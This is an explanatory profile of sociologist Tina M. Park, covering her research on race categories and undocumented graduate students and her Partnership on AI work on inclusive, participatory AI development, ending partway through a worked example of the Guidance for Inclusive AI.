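# Tina M. Park's career, from the sociology of race to Partnership on AI and Upturn

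## Who is Tina M. Park, and what did she research before she worked on AI?

Tina M. Park is an American sociologist who studies how AI and other digital technologies affect workers, communities of colour and other groups with little say over how companies build them. Since 11 May 2026 she has been Executive Director of Upturn, a US nonprofit that does research and advocacy on technology and justice. Before that she spent about five years at Partnership on AI (PAI), where she rose to Head of Inclusive Research and Design before leaving in 2025.

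Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that publishes guidance on responsible AI. Its partners are technology companies, civil society groups and academic bodies. A PAI staff page from early in Park's time there lists board directors from Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, as well as from the American Civil Liberties Union and PolicyLink, an advocacy group for racial and economic equity. Park's field at PAI was participatory design, which means designing a technology with input from the people who will use it or be affected by it. For example, if a city wanted software to rank applications for public housing, a participatory designer would ask applicants what the ranking should weigh before anyone wrote the code.

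Before she worked on AI, Park worked in real estate consulting and housing research and spent more than seven years on a doctorate about race and social statistics.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| Before about 2012 | BA at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); Coro fellowship; economic development consulting; master's in urban planning at New York University (NYU); research at NYU's Furman Center |
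| About 2012 to February 2020 | Doctorate in sociology at Brown University |
| 2018 to 2019 | Pilot study of undocumented law and medical students, alongside the doctorate |
| Until 2025 | Partnership on AI, for about five years |
| 2025 to 2026 | Independent research and consulting |
| From 11 May 2026 | Executive Director of Upturn |

### Planning and property

The biography on that same PAI page gives the fullest account of her early years. She studied political science at UCLA, with minors in Chicana/o studies and public policy. She then held a public affairs fellowship with the Southern California branch of Coro, a nonprofit that trains people for civic leadership by placing them in government offices, businesses and community organisations. In April 2026, Upturn (2026) noted that she sits on Coro's regional advisory board in Northern California.

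Park first specialized in real estate. She worked as an economic development consultant for Economics Research Associates, which became part of the engineering firm AECOM, and for Entertainment + Culture Advisors. At both, she helped public bodies and private developers plan real estate projects around the world. She also took a master's in urban planning at NYU and worked as a researcher at its Furman Center for Real Estate and Urban Policy, where she studied how the Great Recession affected house prices. The biography gives no dates for any of this, but the recession ran from late 2007 to mid-2009 and she started at Brown around 2012, so she probably did the Furman research between the two.

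Park next took up categories that were much more open to dispute than house prices, which are about as clear-cut as social data gets. People may argue over why a house price fell, but they rarely argue over what counts as a price.

### Child health and school

Park wrote a short account of the 2015–16 academic year, her fourth at Brown, which she spent on a fellowship at the university's Population Studies and Training Center. Her title, NICHD fellow, comes from the US federal institute for research on child health. By then she had passed her preliminary exams in social theory and in social demography, the statistical study of the makeup of populations and how it changes.

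She had also just finished a project with Margot Jackson, a sociologist at Brown and her adviser at the Center, on how poor health in early childhood feeds into academic inequality. She used the word "cumulative" in describing the project. For example, a child who is often ill at five may fall a little behind in reading. Because later lessons build on earlier ones, that small gap can become a large one by sixteen, even if the child has long since recovered. But the child may instead catch up. Researchers can learn which happens, and for whom, only by following the same children for years.

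Jackson's own study, *Cumulative Inequality in Child Health and Academic Achievement* (2015), analysed records on 9,252 people from the British National Child Development Study. It examined whether child health is a source of cumulative inequality in school achievement and whether the timing and length of the illness matter. Jackson is its sole author, so it should not be credited to Park, although the subjects match. Jackson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists Park among the students whose master's committees she chaired or sat on, with the date 2015, but lists no joint publication with her. Park's project may well have been her master's thesis, and she and Jackson do not seem to have published its findings together in a journal.

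By the time she finished it, her interests had moved, she wrote, "from examining inequality to looking at the construction of knowledge" about a racialised population. Research on inequality usually takes its groups as given and measures the gaps between them. Park now wanted to study how the groups got into the data and what researchers assume when they use them.

### "Reconstructing Asian Americans"

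By the end of her third year, Park had publicly defended her dissertation proposal, "Reconstructing Asian Americans: An Epistemological and Methodological Intervention in the Study of Race". The epistemological half, about what counts as knowledge and how people acquire it, examined how sociologists and social demographers have studied racial groups, particularly Asian Americans. In the methodological half, Park proposed improving quantitative research on race by borrowing findings from other fields and using different analytical techniques that account for the social and historical contexts affecting race.

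Her published description stops at about that level of generality, but the standard practice she was criticising is easy to set out. A survey asks respondents to tick a box for race. The researcher then fits an equation such as

outcome = a + b × Asian + error

where "Asian" is 1 for people who ticked that box and 0 for the comparison group, usually white respondents. The number b is the average gap between the two. It is also, by simple arithmetic, an average of averages: if the box holds several subgroups, b equals the gap for each subgroup multiplied by that subgroup's share of the people in the box, all added together. So b can sit near zero because everyone in the box resembles the comparison group, or because one subgroup is far above it and another far below. And b will move if the next survey happens to reach more of one subgroup, even though nobody's life has changed.

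History matters because the subgroups arrived in different ways. The United States admitted many Indian engineers on skilled-worker visas and many Cambodians and Hmong as refugees. A researcher who knows only which racial category people chose may attribute to race the effects of immigration law, which selected who could come. Controlling for education doesn't fully solve this problem, because the visa rules also selected people by education.

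Other scholars have examined the same label. Lee and Ramakrishnan (2021) edited *Asian Americans and the Immigrant Integration Agenda*, an issue of the Russell Sage Foundation's social science journal. In it, Lucas Drouhot and Filiz Garip use data to build a typology of Asian Americans that shows the variety within the category.

Broad categories survive because splitting them has drawbacks. Each subgroup has fewer people, so the estimates get noisier, and some subgroups drop out of the analysis because the survey reached only a handful of their members. Broad categories also let researchers compare one decade with the next, and they give civil rights lawyers a number they can use in court. Park wanted to improve the quantitative study of race and did not object to counting as such. She kept her ties to the demographers while she did this work.

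It is unclear how much of the proposal made it into the thesis. Brown University's *Student Placements* dates her doctorate to February 2020, more than four years after she defended the plan, and dissertations can change in that time. Descriptions of her research from around the end of the doctorate mention bias in data and methods in the study of race generally, but not Asian Americans. The project may have widened, or the people writing her biographies may have shortened the description.

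### Who counts as undocumented?

A survey that Park helped to design near the end of her doctorate clearly illustrates the problem she studied, though it concerns legal status and not race. *Education, Not Deportation*, a paper from about 2019 by Escudero, Freeman and colleagues, with Park as third author, describes a pilot study of immigrants in US law and medical schools. It breaks down the 156 respondents by immigration status. Some were undocumented, some had DACA (Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a federal programme that lets certain people who came to the country as children work and protects them from deportation), and some had once had DACA and were now permanent residents.

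There are at least three defensible ways to decide which of these people count as "undocumented", and the team's counts show how each one affects a comparison between the two kinds of school.

| Who counts | Law students (of 55) | Medical students (of 101) | All (of 156) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone undocumented or on DACA, now or in the past | 24 (44%) | 31 (31%) | 55 (35%) |
| Only people undocumented or on DACA now | 16 (29%) | 28 (28%) | 44 (28%) |
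| Only undocumented people without DACA now | 5 (9%) | 10 (10%) | 15 (10%) |

Under the broad definition, law students appear more likely than medical students to come from an undocumented background (44% against 31%). The gap nearly disappears when only current status counts (29% against 28%), because that excludes eleven permanent residents who used to have DACA, eight of whom were in law school. If current DACA holders are excluded as well, the share is slightly higher among medical students.

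The sample is too small to conclude much from a gap of 13 points. Even with more data, the choice of row would depend on the researcher's question. A researcher needs the broad definition to study who grew up without papers and had to get through college that way, but a narrow one to study who might fail to get a professional licence next year.

### The pilot study

Kevin Escudero, a Brown scholar of immigration and social movements, launched the project in 2018. His co-authors were Rachel Freeman, a doctoral candidate in education at UCLA; Vania Pereira, a master's student in American studies at Brown; and Park, who contributed expertise in survey design and methodology, according to the paper. The paper does not specify which questions she wrote.

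In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not shut undocumented children out of free public schooling, but it did not settle the question for higher education. Scholars had since written a good deal about undocumented undergraduates but very little about what came after, and the team started from that gap. Law and medicine were a natural test because a degree in either is of limited use without a licence, and states set the licensing rules. The team listed California, Florida, Illinois and Wyoming as having passed laws that let undocumented people practise as attorneys, Nebraska as having a law covering all professions, and New York as having a court that had admitted one applicant to the state bar, but it had no entries for most other states.

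The team had five questions:

1. Why do undocumented students go for graduate or professional degrees?
2. What barriers do they meet in law and medical school?
3. How do those barriers compare with the ones they met as undergraduates?
4. How have students got past them?
5. How does immigration status affect their plans after graduation?

Escudero and Freeman had done fieldwork and interviews before, and they guessed that students might pursue a further degree as a way to wait for Congress to create a path to citizenship. They also guessed that students would face marginalisation for their race or ethnicity as well as their legal status.

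The survey ran online from October 2018 to January 2019. The team contacted diversity and student affairs offices at accredited law and medical schools in eight northeastern states (Pennsylvania, New Jersey, New York, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Massachusetts, Vermont and New Hampshire), and also recruited through student organisations, email lists and the project's own Facebook and Twitter accounts. Everyone who completed the survey got a $25 gift card. The researchers excluded unfinished surveys and respondents who were citizens by birth, were not enrolled, had answered suspiciously fast or had contradicted themselves on questions that the survey deliberately repeated, which left the 156 respondents.

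Only 28 of the 156 respondents attended school in the eight states the team had targeted. Florida had 47, including 34 of the sample's 38 international students. Two-thirds of the respondents with an undocumented or DACA background gave an East Asian country as their country of origin, but according to figures the paper cites, about 11% of undocumented people in the US come from anywhere in Asia and about 75% from Latin America. Escudero and colleagues attributed the geographic spread to their online recruiting and concluded that the issue extends well beyond one region. It probably does, but the spread is at least as much evidence of where the survey link was shared. An open link that offers a gift card can also attract people who aren't eligible, and speed and consistency checks are better at catching careless respondents than determined ones. The survey's percentages shouldn't be taken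 to represent immigrant students nationally.

The starkest result in the sample concerns mentors. Of the documented students (naturalised citizens and permanent residents), 59% had a personal mentor at their law or medical school, compared with 5% of the undocumented students, or two or three people. Among the undocumented students, 85% had no personal mentor from either their current school or their undergraduate years. The gap was much narrower for academic mentors, whom 67% of documented students and 56% of undocumented students had.

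The paper's table groups the eleven former DACA holders with the undocumented students, although they fit the paper's definition of "documented". If they were counted as documented and every one of them had a mentor, the gap in personal mentoring would still be more than 25 points, but the gap in academic mentoring could close completely. The personal mentoring result is therefore solid for this sample, while the academic one depends on how these eleven people are classified.

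Most of the respondents' funding came from their families, and 90% had at least some family help. They reported an average of about $42,000 from all sources. Fewer than 5% had federal loans. One in five had aid from their university, and all of those were citizens or permanent residents.

Overall, 73% of respondents wanted to work directly in law or medicine, including 81% of medical students but only 58% of law students. The team suspected that licensing explained the gap, since a medical graduate with permission to work can go straight into residency, while a law graduate may need an employer willing to sponsor a visa before finishing the licensing process. A third of the law students mentioned teaching in a faculty post, and nearly as many mentioned another graduate degree.

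Students' certainty about their future also varied with legal status. About 80% of citizens and permanent residents said they would stay in the United States after graduating. Among DACA holders, 52% were sure they would stay and 45% didn't know where they would live. Among undocumented students without DACA, 67% didn't know, but that group had only 15 students.

These results partly answer the questions about barriers and plans, but they do little to explain why students applied or how they overcame the obstacles. The team had left those questions to follow-up interviews with survey respondents who agreed to take part, which were still under way when they wrote the paper. They also did not break down the results on mentoring and money by race, so they did not test their guess that students would face racial as well as legal marginalisation. Escudero and his co-authors planned a national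 survey next, and in the meantime urged universities to create scholarships for undocumented students and hire staff trained to advise them.

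## How did she come to Partnership on AI, and what did her first study there find?

Park finished her doctorate in February 2020, and by November she held a research fellowship at PAI called Methods for Inclusion. PAI's partners had prompted the project. Park and Yang (2020) wrote in *Methods for Inclusion*, the post that launched it, that partners had asked since PAI's earliest days for more input from marginalised communities and from people whom AI developers rarely consult. Park later thanked her colleague Jingying Yang for getting the project started.

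When PAI advertised the fellowship, its main aim was to improve its own outreach. The job notice, Partnership on AI's *PAI Program Initiative Fellowship*, offered nine to twelve months of work from summer 2020. The fellow would compare the people PAI's projects affected with the people PAI was already talking to, identify who was missing, and test ways of reaching them within PAI's own programmes. PAI would then turn the results into a resource for its partners. By the time of the launch post, the project had grown into a study of AI developers in general.

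Park does not seem to have explained publicly why she left academia for this job. PAI said the project drew on her background in sociology and urban planning. Planning was useful because she and Yang wanted to borrow from fields that had argued for decades about how to involve the public. They listed planning as one of these fields, along with civic governance, education, public health and community organising.

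### The Seattle panels

PAI had already made one attempt in 2019, when it worked with the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington on ABOUT ML, its project on how developers should document machine learning systems. The Lab had a method called Diverse Voices, in which a small panel of "experiential experts", people who know a subject from life or work rather than formal training, reads a draft policy document and looks for its faults. The Lab's consultants ran three such panels in Seattle on the first draft of the ABOUT ML report.

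One panel was made up of people who buy IT systems for their organisations. The invitation, in Partnership on AI's *Appendix B*, asked each of them to spend one or two hours reading the draft, two hours in a meeting and another one or two hours checking the revised version. The fee was $200, or between $33 and $50 an hour. The organisers asked panellists what was wrong with the document, what they wished it said and what stories would illustrate their points. Procurement staff are hardly a marginalised group, but they are easy to forget, and they can refuse to buy a system without decent documentation.

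The panels changed the report. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* has coral-coloured boxes that explain concepts in less academic language, which the Diverse Voices panel recommended for lay users. Park and Yang added that the exercise had brought up possible harms and uses that nobody had considered before.

They also found that the method took a lot of time and money and did not suit every stage of research, design and development. More seriously, the people running a panel could not make the project's leaders act on what the panel told them. In *Going public*, a study of commercial AI labs, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) later listed Diverse Voices under "degrees of tokenism" on a well-known ladder of public participation that runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Diverse Voices panellists are paid and listened to carefully, but the ladder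 ranks methods by who holds power, and PAI kept the final say in Seattle.

### Participation and inclusion

This experience led Park and Yang to distinguish participation from inclusion, which became the basis of the whole project. They used "participation" to mean getting other people involved, without specifying who, for how long or for what purpose, so teams tend to measure it by counting participants. Inclusion means that people from many backgrounds have real power to make decisions within the organisation. It also requires organisers to admit that some people can't take part on equal terms without special arrangements.

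Suppose a city wants software to rank applications for public housing. A survey of 2,000 applicants would involve plenty of participation but no inclusion if the city then kept the ranking its staff had in mind all along. Giving three applicants a vote on the committee that approves the ranking, and paying for childcare so that they can attend, would be much more inclusive, even with far fewer participants. Those three still couldn't speak for everyone on the waiting list, and somebody would have to choose them.

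In *Paving an Intentional Path Towards Inclusion in AI Development*, an essay for a Japanese collection on AI principles, Park (2021) gave several reasons for inclusion. It brings in customers, and it can produce designs that help everyone. For example, disabled activists in America won dropped kerbs for wheelchair users, but people with pushchairs and suitcases use them too. Above all, she thought inclusion could prevent harm to groups already at a disadvantage.

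Her main example was Twitter, whose software for cropping images favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the software for bias and was trying to diversify its workforce, yet it missed the problem until a user noticed it two years after launch. Park concluded that responsible development requires the participation of users and other people a technology affects. The case shows that outsiders can find problems that in-house tests miss, but it is weaker support for inclusion as Park meant it, because the users complained about a finished product and Twitter alone decided how to respond.

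### What practitioners told her

Park was the primary researcher on the study that followed. The project's FAQ, Partnership on AI's *Methods for Inclusion*, described three phases, which were a review of research on participation in other fields, interviews, and case studies of PAI's own projects during 2021. The interviews were to last an hour and be loosely structured so that people could talk freely. PAI paid $75 for each, a higher hourly rate than the procurement panel received.

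She recruited AI developers and researchers who had already tried some form of participation. She also sought community advocates, including people who worked with undocumented workers, gig workers, sex workers, rural communities and targets of police surveillance. The advocates did not need to know anything about AI. PAI wanted them to explain why people who never think about AI systems would or wouldn't want to work with the developers.

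The study included nearly 70 interviews with practitioners, among them data scientists and user experience (UX) researchers, who study how people use a product. Over a third of the interviewees worked outside the US, the EU, the UK and Canada. In *Making AI Inclusive*, the white paper that reported the results, Park (2022) described the interviews with advocates as supplemental and did not say how many there were. She cited published research, such as work on African Americans' views of the Tuskegee syphilis study, to explain why marginalised people distrust company-led consultations. The study is therefore a much better guide to developers' difficulties than to what communities want from developers.

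Most of the practitioners said their interest in participatory methods came from a personal commitment to social equity. Park found that this commitment made a difference only when the organisation backed it with material support, which for-profit companies often failed to provide. Where managers gave public input a low priority, practitioners had to improvise ways of getting feedback from outside the project team. Some were frustrated by the extra time they spent persuading project managers that such input had any value. Participatory work also takes time, since somebody has to maintain relationships with contributors and interpret what they say. These tasks require different skills from building a model.

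PAI had put out an open call for people who said they used participatory methods, so it isn't surprising that most of them cared about equity. The obstacles they described are more informative, because if enthusiasts struggled to get time and support, their less committed colleagues probably did even less participatory work. Park gave no figures, only words like "majority" and "some". In July 2022 she described the full study, "Towards An Inclusive AI", as forthcoming, but PAI does not seem to have published it separately, so it is hard to check how common each complaint was.

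A study by Groves and colleagues offers some independent support for Park's findings. They interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them practitioners at commercial AI labs, and heard about high costs, unclear responsibility and a lack of reward for the work. One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The researchers concluded that the labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power over decisions. Like Park's interviewees, theirs tended to be people with an interest in the subject, so the study doesn't correct for that bias, but both groups described much the same obstacles.

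### "Making AI Inclusive"

PAI published the white paper on 20 July 2022. Park defined inclusive AI as systems built with active input from people outside the development team. She included both users and "impacted non-users," people affected by an AI system who are neither its users nor its customers.

Her example was the 2020 grading of A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The pandemic had stopped the exams, and an algorithm determined the grades instead. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, was the algorithm's user, and the students were impacted non-users.

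The difference shows up in user research. A researcher who interviewed only Ofqual would have heard about keeping grades in line with earlier years. A student would have been more likely to ask whether a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could still get the top grade, because the algorithm relied partly on each school's record. A study of "users" would have left out the students, who had the most to lose. Teachers are harder to classify because they ranked their pupils for the algorithm but did not run it.

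Park then set out four principles:

1. All participation is labour, and developers should recognise it. They should ask for consent, let people opt out and offer to pay those who take part.
2. Developers must deal with the unequal power between themselves and the public. They control the information and most of the decisions, and many communities remember giving valuable data to others who profited from it.
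3. Participation can happen at every stage of development. Teams too often leave it to the end, when UX researchers gather reactions but may have no power to improve the model.
4. Inclusion belongs together with other principles of responsible AI. Documentation does little for transparency if only engineers can understand it, or if nobody can hold the developer accountable for harm.

The labour principle depends on a very wide definition of participation, which for Park covers "any direct or indirect contribution" to creating, developing, deploying or sustaining an AI system. On that definition, former pupils whose old results were used in the grading algorithm participated in it without knowing. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, takes the opposite view that participating "requires knowing that one is participating".

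Both positions favour consent, but the dispute is about more than words, because the wide definition can help either participants or companies. Park used it to give people a claim to payment and a right to withdraw, while a company could use it to boast of millions of participants who never agreed to anything. She said compensation should reflect how passive a contribution was, what it was for and how much expertise it took, but she didn't work out what a developer would owe for one photograph or one exam result.

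Her three recommendations came with their own limitations, which she listed beside them.

| Recommendation | What Park asked teams to do | Limits she acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate time and resources | Create jobs for managing community relationships, hire from fields such as anthropology and community organising, and leave time to collect and use feedback | Extra staff change little if the team cannot act on what the public tells it |
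| Adopt a strategy before development begins | Identify people whom developers usually overlook, decide when to involve them, set their pay, and give them ways to withdraw and to hold the company accountable | Small teams may lack the resources, no ready-made guidelines existed, and staff may ignore a plan |
| Train staff in ethics as a whole | Run regular workshops for everyone on inclusion and the other principles of responsible AI | Nobody can make uninterested staff learn, and many developers work outside formal organisations |

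### Scale and participant washing

Two years earlier, in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) had questioned whether companies could do this at all. Park cited their paper for her rule on consent, so her labour principle is partly theirs. They pointed out that machine learning already depends on other people's work. ImageNet, a dataset behind many image recognition systems, consists of millions of photographs that hundreds of thousands of people took and online pieceworkers labelled. Companies also consult people in short workshops, which can become a performance if the experts ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues described a much more demanding approach, which they called participation as justice. It requires long partnerships built on trust, in which designers work with a community instead of for it.

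They thought such partnerships were close to impossible in commercial machine learning, mainly because of scale. A software company makes money by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost. Participation depends on context, so advice from one community may be wrong for the next. The company has an incentive to consult people early, in one place, and then stop as the product spreads.

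Suppose a company spends $20,000 consulting patients at one hospital and then sells its software to 500 hospitals. Consulting patients at every hospital would cost $10 million. If the company consults patients only at the first, the other 499 get a product shaped by another hospital's patients.

Park accepted much of this. She wrote that most commercial teams were unlikely to develop products jointly with communities, and that most had modest aims, such as reaching more customers and avoiding the more obvious harms of biased algorithms. Her demand for staff, time and money addresses the complaint that companies spend too little on consultation, but not the complaint about scale. She asked for a strategy for each project, but a single project can be used in hundreds of places, and she herself had noted in 2021 that technology from Japan might be used in Nairobi or Brazil. Partnership on AI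 acknowledged in its *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, which she led in 2025, that the demand for profit, the rush to market and the scale of AI all hinder public engagement.

She was more direct about what she called participant washing, where an organisation exaggerates minimal public input to look more inclusive than it is. Sloane and colleagues had warned of the same thing, calling it "participation-washing". Park argued that if community members have no direct part in decisions, the staff who deal with them need the authority to act in the community's interests, and that without it the public will probably regard the exercise as washing.

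This is a better test than counting participants, because an outsider can ask whether those staff ever changed or stopped anything. But they still work for the company, which can overrule them. Park told teams to plan ways for the public to hold them accountable, but she left it to the company to set these up. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a chapter on AI in public spaces, goes further by proposing rights that give people enforceable standing instead of optional engagement.

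### Access Now's resignation

PAI had no such power over its partners, so Park's recommendations depended on how much influence PAI had with them. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, thought it had very little. Access Now resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member and five weeks before Park and Yang announced their project. PAI had already planned the fellowship by then, so it was not a response to the resignation.

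In its letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role at PAI was shrinking. It had not found that PAI changed the attitudes of member companies or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and it saw no prospect of PAI supporting one. PAI had taken no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition, and its members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors.

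Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director at the time, replied for PAI in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She argued that changing an industry takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She also saw early signs of progress in "incremental choices" by member companies. Her examples were Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images) and PAI's work on fairness and transparency, though she declined to name the companies involved in that work. On facial recognition, she said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact.

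Access Now was one of more than a hundred organisations, and the dispute over facial recognition gave it a separate reason to leave. But its complaint about consultation was specific, and Lyons did not really rebut it. A large company can enter a deepfake contest with little effort and without changing how it treats the public. Two years was a short time to change companies of that size, but Lyons did not name one that had begun to consult civil society more systematically because of PAI.

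## What did she produce as Head of Inclusive Research and Design, and with whom?

Partnership on AI (PAI) promoted Park from research fellow to Head of Inclusive Research and Design, probably in 2021 or 2022. The announcement, *Welcoming New Team Members and Roles at PAI*, is undated, but in it PAI also named Christine Custis head of its work on fairness and safety. The promotion probably came well before 27 March 2023, because Custis was director of programmes and research by then, when she and Park gave an online talk listed in the Global Democracy Coalition's *Turning Inclusive Research and Design into Practice and Developing AI Responsibly*.

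Park's new job was to make PAI's research, programmes and partnerships more inclusive. Her largest piece of work, though, was for companies, an online resource called the Guidance for Inclusive AI. It covers public engagement, meaning any organised way a developer seeks input from people outside its own team. PAI published it in spring 2025, after two years of work with a panel of outside experts.

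### The Global Task Force for Inclusive AI

Partnership on AI (PAI) launched the panel in early 2023 to turn existing research on public engagement into practices that AI teams could adopt. It was responding to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had called for developers to consult the public. PAI reported that Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science director, cited Park's programme at that year's Summit for Democracy.

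In June 2023 PAI named the first 15 members in Partnership on AI's *Industry, Academic, and Civil Society Leaders Join PAI’s Global Task Force* (2023). One of them, Jason Edward Lewis of Concordia University, was no longer on the list when the Guidance came out, and four people had joined. The final 18 came from these places:

| Sector | Members |
|---|---|
| Large companies (6) | Adriana Alvarado Garcia and Juanis Becerra Sandoval (IBM Research), Remi Denton (Google Research), Jerremy Holland (Apple), Emanuel Moss (Intel Labs), Lauren Wilcox (eBay) |
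| Universities (3) | Seeta Peña Gangadharan (London School of Economics), Louise Hickman (Minderoo Centre), Ken Holstein (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Research institutes, advocacy groups and other non-commercial bodies (8) | Anna Colom (Data Tank), Bill Curtis-Davidson (formerly of the Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology), Lara Groves (Ada Lovelace Institute), Tamara Kneese and Jacob Metcalf (Data & Society), Keoni Mahelona (Te Hiku Media), Wilneida Negrón (Coworker.org), Afsaneh Rigot (founder of her own research organisation) |
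| Other (1) | Stephen Rockwell (founder of HumanServices.AI) |

Partnership on AI chose people with long experience of public engagement in corporate settings. It left out members of newly formed responsible AI teams because it wanted advice based on what companies had already tried. The panel included sceptics. Moss had co-written the 2020 paper expressing doubt that commercial machine learning could support real participation, and Groves had led the 2023 study of AI labs.

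PAI acknowledged that every panel member worked professionally in AI and digital technology and earned more than a living wage, unlike many of the people whom companies consult. It added that most members identified as part of a marginalised group and worked closely with their communities. Although the panel was called "Global", most members were based in the US and UK, as PAI noted in *Purpose of the Guidelines*. The panel members wrote the draft, and everyone else could only comment on it.

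Park led the Task Force for PAI and was the lead author of the Guidance. Dalia Hashim, a programme and research lead at PAI, worked with the Task Force and edited the Guidance with Aimee Bataclan. Jiyoo Chang, a former programme and research lead, also worked with the Task Force and co-wrote a workshop paper on the draft. Four outsiders reviewed the text: Anna Kawakami, Evani Radiya-Dixit, Meg Young and Aidan Peppin, who had worked with Groves on the study of AI labs.

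### From draft to launch

On 17 September 2024, Partnership on AI (PAI) released a draft for commercial developers titled "Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI". In *Who These Guidelines Are For*, PAI explained that private companies do much of the innovation but lack the consistent incentives for accountability that a government agency or nonprofit might have. PAI also hoped that a change in companies' practice would spread to the rest of the field.

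In *Stakeholder Engagement for Responsible AI*, Partnership on AI asked for comments from developers, people affected by AI, nonprofits, and the companies and public agencies that buy AI systems. Its five questions included which harms the draft had missed and what format would make the final version easy to use.

The Task Force then tested the draft at the 2024 conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW), an academic meeting on how people use technology together. In *Practicing inclusivity in AI*, Park, Garcia and colleagues (2024) proposed a one-day workshop where researchers and practitioners would apply the draft to particular cases. According to the schedule on the workshop's website, *Practicing Inclusivity in AI*, some participants would present situations that called for public engagement. Each group would pick one, plan a strategy with advice from a Task Force member,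 and pitch it to a mock executive team. The pitch was a sensible test because the practitioners Park had interviewed earlier had struggled to persuade their own managers. The organisers also invited papers arguing that engagement wouldn't work in realistic circumstances.

Google Research also hosted online feedback sessions. Partnership on AI thanked by name 12 people from the CSCW workshop, seven from the Google sessions and five who commented online, and said others preferred to stay anonymous. It did not say how many contributors came from the marginalised communities whose views it had sought.

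The contents page of Partnership on AI's draft *Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI* and the draft's list of best practices, *General Best Practices & Guardrails*, show how much the structure changed before the launch.

| | Draft, September 2024 | Final version, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual term | Stakeholder engagement | Public engagement |
| General advice | Eight best practices, each with a "guardrail" describing the harmful opposite | Nine value statements, each with assumptions to avoid and suggested actions |
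| Situations covered | Six use cases: market needs, data collection, expert feedback, risk assessment, user testing, and designing the engagement itself | Five objectives: market study, data collection, risk assessment, user testing, and oversight of a product already in use |
| Adapting the advice | By use case | By use case and type of AI model, through an interactive tool, with a separate version for beginners |

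The biggest change is the addition of oversight after release. The draft's use cases mostly covered work on a product before release, while the final version also covers outsiders who monitor the released product or help judge users' complaints. PAI does not seem to have published the comments it received, so it's unclear who asked for this. PAI seems to have made the interactive tool in response to its own question about format.

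Both versions also discuss "synthetic participants", AI-generated profiles that stand in for real people in interviews and surveys. Partnership on AI noted that companies see them as a way to save the time and expense of recruiting humans. A company could use them to report a lot of feedback without consulting any real people.

### When not to consult the public

The nine value statements are mostly warnings. They fall into four groups according to what they ask of a company.

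| What a company should do | Value statements, in brief |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to consult people at all | Participation is not good in itself and can be coercive. It cannot fix an inherently harmful product. People should not have to take part in order to protect their rights. |
| Choose participants deliberately | Opening the process does not automatically bring in marginalised people. The public is neither a single bloc nor a mass of unconnected individuals. |
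| Fit the process to the participants | No single method suits every case. Companies should meet participants where they are. Trust may be missing at the start and at the end. |
| Learn how to do it | Good engagement takes training and expertise. |

An invitation to give feedback can be coercive even when it looks harmless. Suppose a software firm asks a hospital's cleaners about a scheduling system that their manager wants to buy. The cleaners may praise it because they think the manager will hear what they say. The firm then learns very little from their feedback, and the cleaners have helped to sell a system they dislike. Partnership on AI advised companies to look for such pressures in advance, with help from community leaders, and to assess the risks of the consultation as well as those of the product.

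PAI was just as firm about harmful products, giving as examples AI weapons, tools for making pornographic deepfakes, and constant surveillance through facial recognition. PAI called it "antithetical" to involve people in designing something that damages their well-being, since the company could use their insights to make the damage worse. For instance, protesters who told a surveillance firm how they avoid its cameras would be helping the firm find them. PAI recommended that companies decide in advance how to respond if participants identified a clear harm, with withdrawal from the project as one option.

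This goes a little further than PAI's position in 2020, when it took no view on whether anyone should use facial recognition. But it still leaves companies to judge whether their own products are inherently harmful, and few think they are. The principle works best where the harm is obvious, as with weapons and deepfake pornography, and is much less useful for software that screens job applicants, which its maker may sincerely believe is fairer than a human recruiter.

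PAI wrote that in an ideal world affected communities could reject harmful technologies outright, but conceded that "these are not our current circumstances". Under the Guidance, a company sets the limits of what participants can change, which falls well short of inclusion as Park had defined it in 2020.

Park (2025) defended the compromise in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*, an essay written after a symposium on participatory AI in Paris. She argued that companies already have great freedom to decide who takes part in developing AI, and that they will follow advice only if it reflects their incentives. She also wanted systems that would let the public hold decision-makers to their commitments, which a voluntary guide cannot provide. Her case for accepting a modest standard instead of a stricter one therefore depends heavily on whether companies adopt it.

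### One product, step by step

Suppose a company is considering software to detect fraud on the prepaid cards a state uses to pay food benefits. The state agency would buy the software, which would freeze a card after suspicious spending. The cardholders would be impacted non-users, like the A-level students in Park's earlier example.

The team first defines its purpose. In the version for experienced developers, Partnership on AI offers three types of model and five objectives, which makes 15 combinations. Fraud detection is one of its examples of a "specialized narrow-purpose model". Since nothing exists yet and the team wants to know what people need, the objective is a market study. The team then gets advice in five stages:

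1. **Incentives and risks.** The team discusses its own biases and agrees with senior managers on why it is consulting people. It also looks up past harms and acknowledges them to participants. Here, that might mean earlier fraud systems that wrongly cut people off.
2. **Participants.** PAI advises companies to "design from the margins", starting with unusual users who face the greatest risk of direct harm. The team might recruit people with no fixed address, and people who shop for a disabled relative in another town and so have odd spending patterns. It should also invite critics, such as welfare lawyers, and publish its selection criteria.
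3. **Capacity.** Managers decide what participants can change. Could they rule out automatic freezes, or only reword the text message that announces one? The budget should cover pay, travel, childcare and translation, as well as staff time for follow-up.
4. **The relationship.** The team explains how it will stay in touch and leaves time for matters outside its questions. Cardholders may say that they mind the freeze less than the two weeks it takes to lift it. Some may also mention spending that breaks the benefit rules, so the team should arrange access to legal support.
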